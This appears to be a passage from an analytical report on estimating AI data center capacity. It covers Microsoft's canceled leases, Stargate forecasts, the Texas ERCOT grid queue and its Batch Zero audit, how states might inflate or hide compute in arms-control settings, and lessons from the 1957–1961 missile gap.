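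The government's own investment figure for north-east England was even less closely tied to construction. TelecomTV's *US tech giants underpin UK's digital infrastructure future* quotes the government's announcement that the investment firm Blackstone had committed £10 billion to a site in Blyth, with "the potential for an additional £20bn" from future partners. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption later used a freedom of information request to ask where the £20 billion came from. According to *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), whose author advised the group on its report, the figure was officials' estimate of how much more investment it would take to use the site's electricity supply.

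The officials had calculated the £20 billion from the power supply, so converting it back into gigawatts would only recover the figure they started with. Ten large data centers in the region had received planning permission six months earlier, and the zone's creation added no others.

### Microsoft's canceled leases

Cancellations can mislead trackers as much as announcements. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen told clients that Microsoft had canceled leases for "a couple of hundred" megawatts with at least two data center operators, let letters of intent for more than 1 GW expire, and dropped several land deals. In March they raised their estimate to 2 GW of projects abandoned in the United States and Europe over six months. The analysts relied on industry conversations, not published contracts, so 2 GW is best treated as a rough upper figure.

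Microsoft replied that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some areas but still planned to spend more than $80 billion that fiscal year. In July it told investors that it had opened more than 2 GW of new capacity in the previous 12 months. Microsoft was opening data centers at a record pace when it canceled its options on others.

TD Cowen's explanation was that Microsoft had reserved more capacity than it expected to need, partly because it had decided not to support some of OpenAI's additional training work. OpenAI still needed that capacity and was turning to Oracle and other suppliers, so some of the demand moved from Microsoft's plans to Stargate's. The analysts also reported that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity Microsoft gave up. A tracker who subtracted the full 2 GW from a world total would have removed data centers that other companies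 were about to use.

Press accounts of these events often use "canceled" for several different things:

| Event | Example | Effect on operating capacity | Correction to a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reservation lapses | Microsoft's expired letters of intent | none | remove it only if the forecast included it |
| A tenant ends a lease | Microsoft's couple of hundred megawatts | none, unless the building was running | lower the odds until the owner finds another tenant |
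| An owner pauses a phase | Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin | none | move the capacity to a later year |
| Another tenant takes over | 900 MW beside Stargate's Abilene campus | none | change the tenant and keep the total |

Lapsed reservations matter least, because many of them are for buildings that don't exist. The developer keeps the land and its place in the grid queue and can offer both to someone else. An ended lease is more serious, since the developer may have borrowed against the rent. But buildings with power are scarce enough that the developer will probably find a new tenant.

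Microsoft was building its Fairwater site in Wisconsin for itself, so it had no lease to cancel there. In January 2025 it paused the second phase, saying that it wanted to review the project's scope and how recent changes in technology might affect the design. Work on the first phase continued, and its building opened in April 2026. The redesigned second phase should start opening in 2028. Someone who removed all of Fairwater from a capacity forecast in January 2025 would have missed the building that opened in 2026. Removing only the second phase would have been right for 2026 and 2027 but probably wrong for 2028.

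The takeover at Abilene shows how far a headline can be from the change in capacity. In March 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had declined to expand there. It had planned to take the site from 1.2 to 2.1 GW, but decided to put the additional capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe for the neighboring 900 MW. The correct change to the American total was zero, or an increase of 0.9 GW if OpenAI did find the same capacity at another site. Subtracting 0.9 GW would have been wrong in both cases. (OpenAI's announced expansion was 600 MW, which may be the same project measured in IT power.)

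A legal notice can also look like a cancellation. In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer of Project Jupiter a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from its obligations when events are beyond its control. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that Oracle was staying in the project but wanted to delay its payments if the campus missed its 2028 date. Oracle said the project was still on schedule, but a tenant sure of that would have had little reason to send the notice. A tracker should lower the odds that the campus meets its 2028 date and leave the odds for 2030 nearly unchanged.

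### Which approach would have come closest

A tracker's January 2025 forecast of how much Stargate capacity would be operating in November 2026 can now be compared with the best available estimate, which is about 824 MW of IT power, all at Abilene. This estimate excludes any capacity CoreWeave runs for OpenAI under the Stargate name, for which there is no public figure.

If the $500 billion had been spent evenly over four years, $229 billion worth of capacity, or 6.0 GW, would have been in service by then. Multiplying that by the two-thirds chance of construction from the Federal Reserve study gives 4.0 GW, still almost five times the actual capacity. The tracker would have needed a weight of 14 percent to get the right answer, and nothing known in January 2025 suggested that number.

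A tracker that counted only visible construction at Abilene would have recorded 206 MW for the first two buildings, or 412 MW if it also included the next two, where work was probably just starting. Those figures are too low by half or more, but the error is at most about 0.6 GW, compared with 3.2 GW for the weighted headline. The error also shrank quickly. By November 2025, Epoch AI was counting all eight buildings, and its forecast of when the site would pass 1 GW was off by only four months.

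Counting chips would not have exposed the headline. Nvidia's shipments for 2026 alone need about 12 GW of IT power, so manufacturers could easily have supplied 13 GW over four years. The few thousand chips in Britain were too few to notice in the world total. Chip counts did better on Microsoft's cancellations. Giving up a lease doesn't remove any chips, so a tracker based on chip counts would have had nothing to correct.

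Counting visible construction also works in most of the other cases. It assigns no capacity to the scaffolding yard in Essex and would have excluded most of Microsoft's lapsed reservations. It is less accurate in Wisconsin, where a tracker who had counted the second phase before the pause would have expected it years too early.

Counting only visible construction would therefore have given the most accurate estimate of capacity within about two years. For the end of 2028, it would probably have given the least accurate one, because in January 2025 it would have missed six of the seven Stargate sites, with more than 8 GW of planned capacity between them. Weighting announced sites by their odds of being built should give a closer estimate for that date, but only from the second half of 2025, when OpenAI and its developers had named sites that a tracker could assign odds to.

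## How much of the demand in grid-connection queues is real

Grid-connection requests can overstate demand because a developer may file several for the same project, and until recently each one cost very little. They look like firmer evidence than press releases because the developer has to name a site, a load in megawatts and a start date, and the utility keeps the request on file. OpenAI and its partners gave less detail than that in their January 2025 announcement.

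Texas is the most extreme case. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, had requests for about 48 GW from large users in 2023. By June 2026 the total was about 474 GW, roughly 90 percent of it for data centers, according to *ERCOT Update* by its chief executive, Vegas (2026). ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) puts the state's record peak demand at 85.5 GW, on August 10, 2023, though some researchers use about 91 GW. Serving every request on top of that peak would take a grid more than six times as large. Henry's *Large Load Update* counts 80 requests for more than 1 GW each, which together exceed 80 GW, close to the record peak.

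The total in ERCOT's large-load queue can also jump for reasons unrelated to demand. In March 2026 it rose by 172 GW in a single update, to 410 GW. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributes the rise to a batch of requests that one utility, Oncor, had forwarded. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial dataset built from ERCOT's slides, traces about 140 GW of the rise to 137 newly received submissions. A tracker who read the queue as a measure of demand would have concluded that in one month developers had planned new load equal to about twice ERCOT's record peak demand.

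Far less capacity is running. ERCOT (2026) sorted its April total of 445.8 GW by how far each request had got:

| Stage in April 2026 | Capacity | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Interconnection requirements met | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to connect, not operating | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
| Observed operating | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

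ERCOT had approved 9.1 GW, or 2 percent. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) says the operating figure adds up each site's highest consumption so far, even if the sites peaked at different times. lli-radar gives only 3.9 GW for March, perhaps because it uses a narrower measure. BloombergNEF's figure of 8.9 GW for Texas at the end of 2025 is higher than both, but it measures capacity rather than consumption and probably includes many older and smaller data centers.

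The 1.3 percent isn't a completion rate, because most of the requests are recent and some have dates as late as 2033. The 48 GW in the queue in 2023 is a fairer baseline. Even if all 5.9 GW came from those early requests, only about 12 percent of that capacity was in use by April 2026. Some of the remaining sites will still open, and sites already running may not have reached full load.

### Why developers file more than they build

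Until this summer, a developer could join the Texas queue by filling in an information form (Cobler 2026, *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers*). The Compute Law Blog, citing ERCOT, puts the fee for a grid study at $14,000 per request, or $14 per megawatt for a 1 GW campus that costs about $30 billion to build and equip. ERCOT could, but didn't have to, cancel a project that missed a 180-day deadline, so inactive requests could stay in the queue.

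A place in the queue can also have resale value. Where the wait for power runs to years, land with a finished study and an early connection date is worth more than land without them. A speculator can take an option on a site, request a gigawatt for a campus with a real address but no tenant, and look for a buyer. If a buyer would pay $10 million for the position, a $14,000 study pays for itself on average whenever the chance of a sale is better than about one in 700, ignoring the cost of the land option.

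Serious developers inflate the queue too. Suppose a company wants one 1 GW campus and has a 60 percent chance of finding the tenant and the money. It doesn't know which utility can deliver power first, so it files with three of them:

- The queues show 3 GW.
- The company will build at most 1 GW.
- The expected capacity is 0.6 GW.
- A tracker who gives each request a 60 percent chance gets 1.8 GW, three times too much.

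If a company files three 1 GW requests for a single campus that has a 60 percent chance of being built, and each site is equally likely, the right weight for each request is 20 percent. If the campus goes ahead, the company withdraws the other two requests, and the records then show 2 GW of cancellations for a project that succeeded. A tracker could correct for this by matching requests from the same company, but ERCOT publishes its queue only as aggregate megawatts. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that experts think a substantial part of the queue's 474 GW may be speculative or duplicated, but nobody outside ERCOT can calculate how much.

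### Batch Zero

Under the older procedure, which ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025) describes, each request got its own study. This works badly with hundreds of requests. A study that ignores the others finds too few new lines, while one that assumes they will all be built plans for what CSIS's *The Texas Energy Reference Design* (2026) calls "phantom load growth". On June 18, 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a joint study called Batch Zero for projects of 75 MW or more. It works in stages:

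1. By July 10, a project needed an existing grid study that qualified and a dynamic model, which is technical data on how its equipment will behave on the grid.
2. By July 24, its utility had to send ERCOT the eligibility papers. Soos (2026), in *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*, notes that most projects also had to post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt by that date.
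3. ERCOT sorts the projects into base load, studied load and excluded load. Under ERCOT's *Large Load Additions at New or Modification of Existing Load Interconnection(s)* (2026), base load needs no further study in the batch. The studied projects compete for what the grid can still supply.
4. ERCOT studies the whole system at once and allocates megawatts to each project for every year from 2028 to 2032. The results are due by April 9, 2027.
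5. Developers then make a formal commitment or drop out. According to ERCOT's *Batch Study Update* (2026), a second study covers only the committed projects and leads to a single transmission plan.

The first two deadlines had a large effect. Vegas gave this preliminary count for July 28 (the average sizes are calculated from it):

| Status | Projects | Capacity | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
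| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW | 430 MW |
| Eligible, class undecided | 49 | 25 GW | 510 MW |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 GW | 900 MW |
| Excluded, no dynamic model | 47 | 20 GW | 430 MW |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW | 870 MW |

About 205 GW was eligible and 294 GW was not. The rows add up to 498 GW, 24 GW more than the June total, possibly because developers kept filing. Nearly half the projects were eligible, but projects without a qualifying study are on average twice the size of those eligible as base load, so counting megawatts instead of projects makes the queue look less mature than it is.

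The 205 GW is still 2.4 times the state's record demand, and some projects needed little to get on the list. In April, requests with at least one submitted study totaled about 125 GW. By late July, projects with a qualifying study totaled about 224 GW, including those that lacked a model. The increase may partly reflect ERCOT accepting kinds of study in July that it hadn't counted in April. But some developers probably rushed to get a study before a deadline, and paying $14,000 for one is weak evidence that a developer will spend $30 billion on a project.

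### The governor's audit

On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the commission to verify and audit every data center in the process before letting any more proceed. A project that breaks the rules "must be denied connection to the Texas grid", according to the letter quoted in Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). ERCOT stopped classifying projects the same day, according to its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026). Cobler's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (2026) reported that ERCOT had already planned an audit, so the order mainly moved it earlier and added requirements.

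ERCOT also stopped approving the connection of data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. ERCOT (2026) told the commission that this affected 17 sites through the end of the year, all of which had completed every other step, with a combined peak demand of 6.6 GW over five years. Because 6.6 GW is more than all the large loads ERCOT had observed operating in April, its operating total for late 2026 will probably be a poor measure of how much developers have finished. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports a BloombergNEF estimate that the delay could cost projects up to $15 billion. Spread over 49.8 GW, this is $0.3 billion per gigawatt, about 1 percent of the cost of a data center. Such a delay should postpone a project without much changing its chance of completion.

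In the audit, ERCOT asks developers for documents to support claims that many had so far backed only with a signed statement. The required documents depend on how each project qualified.

| Claim | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|
| The developer controls the site | deed, lease, purchase agreement or option |
| It has ordered equipment with long lead times | purchase orders and delivery schedules |
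| Someone will use the power | binding contract with the customer, or the developer's own retail power agreement |
| Builders are committed | signed construction and substation contracts |
| The money is in place | letter of credit, bank statement, interconnection agreement |

Developers must also disclose any "substantially similar" requests, along with their progress on permits, backup generation and power purchases. Disclosing similar requests is the most direct check on duplicates, and it should work well inside Texas, where ERCOT can compare a developer's answer with other requests in the queue. For sites in Ohio or Virginia, ERCOT has to rely on what the developer reports. A disclosed duplicate may also remain in the queue, because developers must report similar requests but don't have to withdraw them.

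ERCOT will inspect some base-load sites whose developers want power before April 1, 2027. A project that fails verification or doesn't answer loses its place in Batch Zero. That penalty matters because most Texas data center operators ignored an earlier state survey of their water use, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. A second questionnaire, about effects on communities, covers sites as small as 25 MW.

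The results are still pending. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) gave projects provisional classes on September 3, subject to verification. On December 1, ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page had the questionnaires and forms but no findings. The audit report is due on December 10, and the commission meets a week later.

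### What happened when Ohio asked for money

AEP Ohio, a utility, has already tested a stronger filter. Under terms that state regulators approved in July 2025, a large new data center must pay for at least 85 percent of the power it signs up for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Such terms make duplicate requests very expensive. A developer who signed for 1 GW with each of three utilities, but used power from only one, would pay for 2.7 GW if it used the full gigawatt there, because it would also owe for 0.85 GW at each of the other two.

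Ohio's drop of more than half is a rough estimate of the share of an unfiltered queue that developers won't back with money. Applied to the 474 GW in Texas, the same ratio gives 205 GW, which is also the capacity eligible for Batch Zero. The match is a coincidence, because Texas excluded most of its 294 GW for lacking a study, before anyone had audited contracts or finances. A payment rule as strict as Ohio's might remove much of what is left. Some of the 17 GW of data centers that left Ohio's queue may have moved to another state or switched to generating their own power.

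AEP Texas asks customers for proof of financial capability and site control, upfront construction funding, and disclosure of overlapping requests. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* describes AEP's 41 GW of contracted load as a much stronger sign of real demand than a place in the queue, but says not all of it is likely to connect on the dates customers have planned.

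Adding up queues from different regions reintroduces duplicates. A Reuters review found more than 700 GW of requests across several American regions, nearly four times the total capacity that S&P expects the whole country to have in 2030. A developer who files in both Texas and Ohio appears twice in that total, and neither grid operator can see the request made to the other. Stricter rules may be coming elsewhere. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM, whose territory includes Ohio, has proposed studying new power plants and large users together in a one-year review. Other operators' filings include rules for users who bring their own generating capacity. Such rules would make speculative requests more expensive, though their main aim is to keep the grid supplied.

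### How the Texas filter can go wrong

A real project can fail on its paperwork. ERCOT received 41 requests for exceptions to the Batch Zero rules and didn't plan to advance at least 27 of them. Of these, 21 concerned a missing study, and three came in late or from the developer instead of the utility. ERCOT was willing to consider nine requests about the deadline for posting security. It had also reviewed 290 dynamic models by August 20 and found only about 18 percent acceptable at first, so a bad model is weak evidence about whether a project is real.

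Some developers submitted sites as already energized, but ERCOT decided that they didn't qualify under that rule. ERCOT planned to seek permission for these developers to apply under another rule, and they would have 14 business days to submit the documents. A developer who misses that deadline can't connect the load until a later study. A tracker who dismissed such a site as phantom demand could be excluding one of the most advanced projects in the state.

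Well-funded speculators can meet the security requirement. The security for a 1 GW project is $50 million, about 3,600 times the old study fee but only 0.17 percent of the cost of building and equipping the campus. ERCOT accepts a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay, so the developer doesn't have to hand over cash. Whether the developer can get the security back matters more than its size. A speculator who could lose the $50 million needs a very good chance of a sale, while one who gets it back on withdrawal risks only the bank's charges, perhaps a million dollars a year. E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers* mentions nonrefundable fees among the new standards, and the Compute Law Blog describes a proposed nonrefundable charge of another $50,000 per megawatt when the developer signs an interconnection agreement. Nonrefundable charges should deter speculators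 better than a refundable deposit.

The land requirement is also easy to meet, because an option on the land counts as site control and the holder can let it lapse. Site inspections cover only certain base loads, which excludes the 114 GW of studied load. That is the largest eligible group and has the largest average project size, so speculation there would distort a forecast the most.

Grid-connection queues omit sites that never asked for a connection. A data center that generates all its own power and has no link to the grid generally falls outside the process (ERCOT, 2026). This could be a large omission nationally, given Cleanview's 10 GW of projects with on-site power, although some of those sites will also have a grid connection. The 474 GW also excludes smaller sites, including 157 data center and cryptocurrency projects in Texas between 25 and 75 MW, which totaled about 8.8 GW in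 April. Tougher filters may increase both omissions by giving developers a reason to leave the grid or stay below the size threshold.

### Completion odds after the audit

Even before the results are known, expected national growth limits how much of the Texas queue is likely to be built by 2030. At the pace Jefferies considers realistic, the United States would add 75 to 100 GW of data centers by the end of 2030. Texas had 19 percent of American capacity at the end of 2025. If it gets the same share of the growth, it will add 14 to 19 GW, or 3 to 4 percent of the 474 GW in the queue. If it gets half of the growth, it will add 38 to 50 GW, which is 8 to 11 percent of the queue and 18 to 24 percent of the eligible capacity. A tracker who gives the average eligible gigawatt much more than a one-in-four chance of being built by 2030 is therefore assuming either that Texas will take most of the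 country's growth or that Jefferies's estimate is far too low.

Projects nearing connection are better evidence of demand in 2027 than the queue. Besides the 17 sites waiting for approval, ERCOT expected six projects with 2.0 GW to be ready to connect in the first quarter and listed 17 more with 6.9 GW as possible for the second. The three groups total about 15 GW. They will take years to reach full load, and the audit could still remove some, but their developers have done much more than fill in a form.

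How far a pass should raise a project's odds depends on how well the audit separates real projects from speculative ones. Suppose developers will eventually build a share r of the eligible capacity. If a real project passes with probability a and a speculative one with probability b, then:

P(built | passed) = r × a ÷ (r × a + (1 − r) × b)

The table assumes that r is 20 percent and applies three invented pairs of pass rates to the 205 GW.

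| Real projects that pass | Speculative projects that pass | Capacity that passes | Odds after a pass | Odds after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 70 GW | 53% | 3% |
| 90% | 50% | 119 GW | 31% | 5% |
| 60% | 30% | 74 GW | 33% | 13% |

Nearly the same capacity passes the audit in the first and third rows, but the odds that a project that passes will be built are 53 percent in the first and 33 percent in the third. In the third row, the audit also rejects about 16 GW that developers will build. A headline that Texas has rejected 130 GW of data centers would fit either row. Knowing why projects were rejected would help distinguish the two cases. A project rejected for having no customer contract and no equipment on order is much less likely to be built, while one rejected for sending a form to the wrong office is nearly as likely to be built as before, but at a later date.

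The same applies to the 274 GW that had no qualifying study in July. E&E News reports that ERCOT probably won't have rules for later batches until February 2027, so very little of that capacity is likely to have grid power by 2028. Some of it could by 2032, if the developers are still interested when the next batch opens.

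## Whether a state could use unbuilt projects to mislead trackers

Developers inflate the Texas queue for commercial reasons, but a government could use the same confusion to mislead trackers. The Federation of American Scientists lists intentional obfuscation, changed plans and delays among the reasons commercial announcements can be wrong. Its example, the data center in Ajman, may just be optimistic marketing. Research on AI verification concentrates on existing data centers that states hide. That a state could also exploit unbuilt ones is an inference from this research and from the history of arms control.

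### Four ways a state could benefit

A state could announce far more capacity than it will build in order to look stronger. Rivals who believed it might conclude that export controls had failed, or offer concessions to a competitor that seemed about to overtake them. Suppose a state has 3 GW operating, announces another 12 GW for the next two years, and can get chips for only 2 GW of that. A tracker who gives the announced projects a 50 percent chance of being built would forecast 9 GW, when at most 5 GW could be running.

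Data on chip supply would correct this error without anyone checking individual sites, and electricity data could help too. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suggested that the growth figures were too high. Twelve gigawatts of real data centers running at 70 percent of capacity would use about 74 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as Austria, and national electricity statistics would show that use unless the state falsified them.

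Announced projects could also make a real facility harder to find. Suppose a state has one undeclared data center in a region where developers have proposed hundreds of others. A tracker might mistake the real facility for another project that will never be built, or waste inspections on empty land. Satellite images would rule out sites with no construction, and inspectors would have to visit the rest.

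A reported delay can mislead trackers as much as an announcement can. If officials let people believe a project has stalled while builders keep working, trackers will lower its odds of completion or remove it from their lists, and the state will gain capacity that is missing from their estimates. A tracker who wrote off the delayed Nebius site in New Jersey would have made the same mistake, though nobody there was trying to deceive anyone. To guard against this, trackers should keep checking sites that the press has reported as abandoned. Satellite images like those that Epoch AI uses would show that work was continuing, and heat would show that a finished building was running.

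An arms control agreement would create a motive to overstate capacity in official declarations. Suppose a treaty requires each state to cut its capacity to 40 percent below a declared baseline. A state with 6 GW in operation and 4 GW of unbuilt projects declares 10 GW. Its limit after the cut is 6 GW, so it cancels the unbuilt projects and switches nothing off. A rival that really has 10 GW must shut down 4 GW. If T is a state's true capacity, D is what it declares and c is the required cut as a share of D, then:

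Real cut = T − (1 − c) × D, or zero if the result is negative

A state with true capacity T that declares capacity D would lose nothing from a cut of fraction c if D were at least T ÷ (1 − c). It would have to overstate its capacity by 67 percent to avoid the effect of a 40 percent cut, and by 25 percent for a 20 percent cut. Trackers would wrongly believe that the state had given up capacity unless they had a count of the chips it held on the day of the declaration.

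### One facility among 300 sites

Suppose that a region has 300 candidate sites, and exactly one of them is an undeclared AI facility. A tracker has an indicator, such as cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. The indicator is 90 percent sensitive, which means that it has a 90 percent chance of flagging the real facility. It also gives a false alarm at 10 percent of the other sites. On average, the tracker will flag:

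- Real facility: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
- Other sites: 299 × 0.10 = 29.9

The probability that a flagged site is the real one is 0.9 ÷ 30.8, or about 3 percent. The indicator is right nine times out of ten, but it wrongly flags a tenth of the innocent sites, and these far outnumber the one real facility.

If the tracker adds a second, independent indicator with the same error rates and keeps only the sites that both of them flag, the probability rises to about 21 percent:

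(1 × 0.9²) ÷ (1 × 0.9² + 299 × 0.1²) = 0.81 ÷ 3.80 = 21%

A third indicator would raise it to 71 percent. But the real facility has only an 81 percent chance of triggering both of the first two indicators, and a 73 percent chance of triggering all three. Koopmanschap and Barten write that combining independent methods makes detection more likely, which is true if triggering one indicator is enough to put a site on the list. The list would then include the real facility 99 percent of the time, but it would also include about 57 innocent sites.

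The length of the list matters because governments accept few inspections. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). If inspectors had to choose from the 31 or so sites that one indicator flags, they would have about a 20 percent chance of finding the facility in seven visits. Two indicators would leave about four sites, raising the chance to about 80 percent with seven visits and about 60 percent with three.

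Adding nominal sites makes the tracker's job harder:

| Candidate sites | Chance a site is real after one flag | After two flags | Innocent sites with two flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 45% | 1 |
| 300 | 3% | 21% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 7.5% | 10 |

All the two-flag figures assume that the indicators are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely at the same site. Suppose the tracker relies on building permits and newspaper reports, and one ministry both issues the permits and decides what newspapers print. A single decision can then produce both flags. The newspaper report adds no evidence beyond the permit, and the probability stays at 3 percent however many papers carry the story. Even if only half of the sites that falsely trigger the first indicator also trigger the second, the probability after two flags is 5 percent instead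 of 21.

Two indicators can be wrong for the same reason even when nobody is deceiving trackers. A refrigerated warehouse has heavy cooling and uses power around the clock, so it could trigger both a cooling indicator and an electricity indicator. Trackers should therefore look for evidence from people who would make different mistakes, such as a foreign satellite company and an overseas chip supplier. The contracts and bank letters that Texas now requires from developers help because they involve outside firms. They would be much weaker evidence in a country whose government could tell the banks and builders what to sign.

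### Why empty sites make poor decoys

A tracker can easily rule out projects that exist only on paper once it knows their planned locations. If satellite images show bare ground at 250 of the 300 sites, 50 candidates remain. The probability that a flagged site is the real one then rises to 16 percent after one flag and 62 percent after two.

To pass that check, a nominal site would need real construction. Based on cost figures from Epoch AI and Digital Realty, a bare shell costs $2.4 to $3 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Suppose the real facility has 30 MW and cost $1.1 billion. A shell of the same size would cost $72 to $90 million, so 299 decoy shells would cost $22 to $27 billion, or about 20 times as much as the real facility. They would still lack cooling units and substations. Finishing the buildings and utility works would bring the total to about $108 billion, and a state that had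 spent that much would probably prefer to install chips in the buildings.

Governments also have better information than public analysts, including sharper satellite images, intercepted communications and human sources. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities than open research suggests. A bluff that fooled Epoch AI might therefore not fool a rival government, though publishing the evidence might reveal how that government got it.

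A large deception would also need developers, lenders, utilities and local officials to support a false story, and any of them could expose it. In reply to the objection that states would cheat, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote the draft treaty with the 16-chip limit, says it expects whistleblowers, along with supplier audits, inspections and analysis of satellite images and power use, to make large projects hard to hide.

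These objections are convincing when the deception depends on making empty sites look real. They are weaker when a state passes off an active project as stalled, because the building is real and only the state's account of it is false. They hardly apply to an inflated baseline, because if a treaty lets a state count unbuilt data centers, the state doesn't need to convince anyone that they exist.

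### Remote sensing, declarations and inspections

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. In a test they cite, an automated image classifier found every data center above that size and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four of those. They think we can't rule out that a state could actively hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

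Such limits matter less for announced projects, because trackers know where to look. But outsiders can learn only a limited amount even about known sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that without a rival's cooperation, states can see the broad shape of its investment in computing and power, but cannot learn in any detail what its computers are doing.

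For that reason, most proposals start with declarations, usually modeled on nuclear agreements. Under those agreements, states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and international inspectors regularly check these accounts (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). The inspectors also use voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to look for undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a similar system for AI. States would report which data centers hold AI chips and keep a registry of the chips, and inspectors would check that a random sample of them was present.

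Random sampling is very good at detecting an inflated baseline. If 20 percent of the registered chips don't exist, the chance that 20 random checks all find a chip is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. If only 5 percent don't exist, inspectors need about 60 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. They don't have to visit every data center or learn what the chips are doing.

A sample of registered chips can't reveal chips that the state left out. Koopmanschap and Barten use sales figures to estimate how many might be missing. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest, and treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. If those chips were all H100s, they would have about as much computing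 capacity as Stargate's Abilene site, so the limit excludes very little.

Settling the doubtful cases would require inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends visits to suspect sites to follow up on satellite images, news reports and social media posts. Parshall estimates how many visits this might take in the United States. A secret training run of 10^27 operations, completed at a single site within two years, would need about 20,000 H100s and an average of 32 MW. Electricity records would narrow the search to around fifty industrial sites, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. If a developer spread the training over many small groups of chips, many of Parshall's scenarios would require close to 30,000 visits a year, about as many as American workplace safety inspectors already make.

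Foreign inspectors would probably get much less access than domestic ones. Daley argues that an inspected state has to worry about what else its rival will learn, such as how fast it can mobilize computing power or which sites do military work. If it restricts access for that reason, opponents of the agreement can use the resulting doubt to demand stricter inspections. Nominal sites could make this problem worse, because each one that inspectors hadn't visited would give opponents another reason to call the agreement unverifiable, even if all of them were empty.

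### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. American intelligence then greatly overestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would deploy. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) estimated when the country could reach a "substantial operational capability", which it defined as 500 ICBMs with trained units at completed launching sites. It described this number as arbitrary, but 500 became the best-known figure from the estimate.

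The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) shows how the estimates changed. The first row counts missiles and the others count launchers, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.

| Date of estimate | Soviet force | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 ICBMs | mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers | mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers | already operating |

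Even the last figure was too high, and the analysts later reduced it further. The February 1960 forecast was therefore at least 5.6 times too high.

Soviet leaders encouraged the West to overestimate their missile forces. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts Khrushchev's boast that Soviet factories "were turning out missiles like sausages" and notes that potential enemies usually have an incentive to exaggerate. Horelick and Rush (1965), in *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, also describe the claims as an attempt to deceive the West for political gain. Mihalka, in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, tests such claims against the forces the Soviet Union deployed, much as a tracker compares announced capacity with finished data centers.

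But the boasts were only part of the cause. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, also list Soviet secrecy, limited intelligence collection, biased analysis and the real success of the missile tests. According to the CIA's history, the main cause was a lack of evidence. Analysts could see the tests but not the factories, and could not search most of the country for launch sites. They knew that the Soviet Union could build ICBMs and thought it had good reason to, so they projected a large and steady buildup. They later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of the first, cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model.

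A tracker who spreads Stargate's $500 billion evenly over four years makes much the same error. The owner may have both the money and the technical ability, but neither shows how fast it will build.

The analysts also assumed that a lack of evidence for missile bases didn't mean there were none. This was reasonable while they could search very little of the country. If they thought a particular hidden base was as likely to exist as not, finding nothing in a tenth of the possible locations would lower the probability only from 50 to 47 percent, while finding nothing in 95 percent of them would lower it to 5 percent. In April 1960, an interagency group concluded that the Soviet Union had only one operational ICBM site, its test range at Tyuratam. The official forecast for mid-1961 was still largely unchanged when Americans voted that November.

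Satellites eventually settled the matter. The first successful Corona spy satellite mission flew in August 1960, but Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof came only in late 1961. Until then, Air Force generals could still argue for the worst case. Their estimates were often higher than the director of central intelligence's, while the Army's were often lower. The Arms Control Association warns that the experts who judge foreign threats often work for organizations that benefit from alarming projections. AI companies that want faster permits or looser rules would have a similar reason to quote a rival's announced gigawatts as if they were certain to be built.

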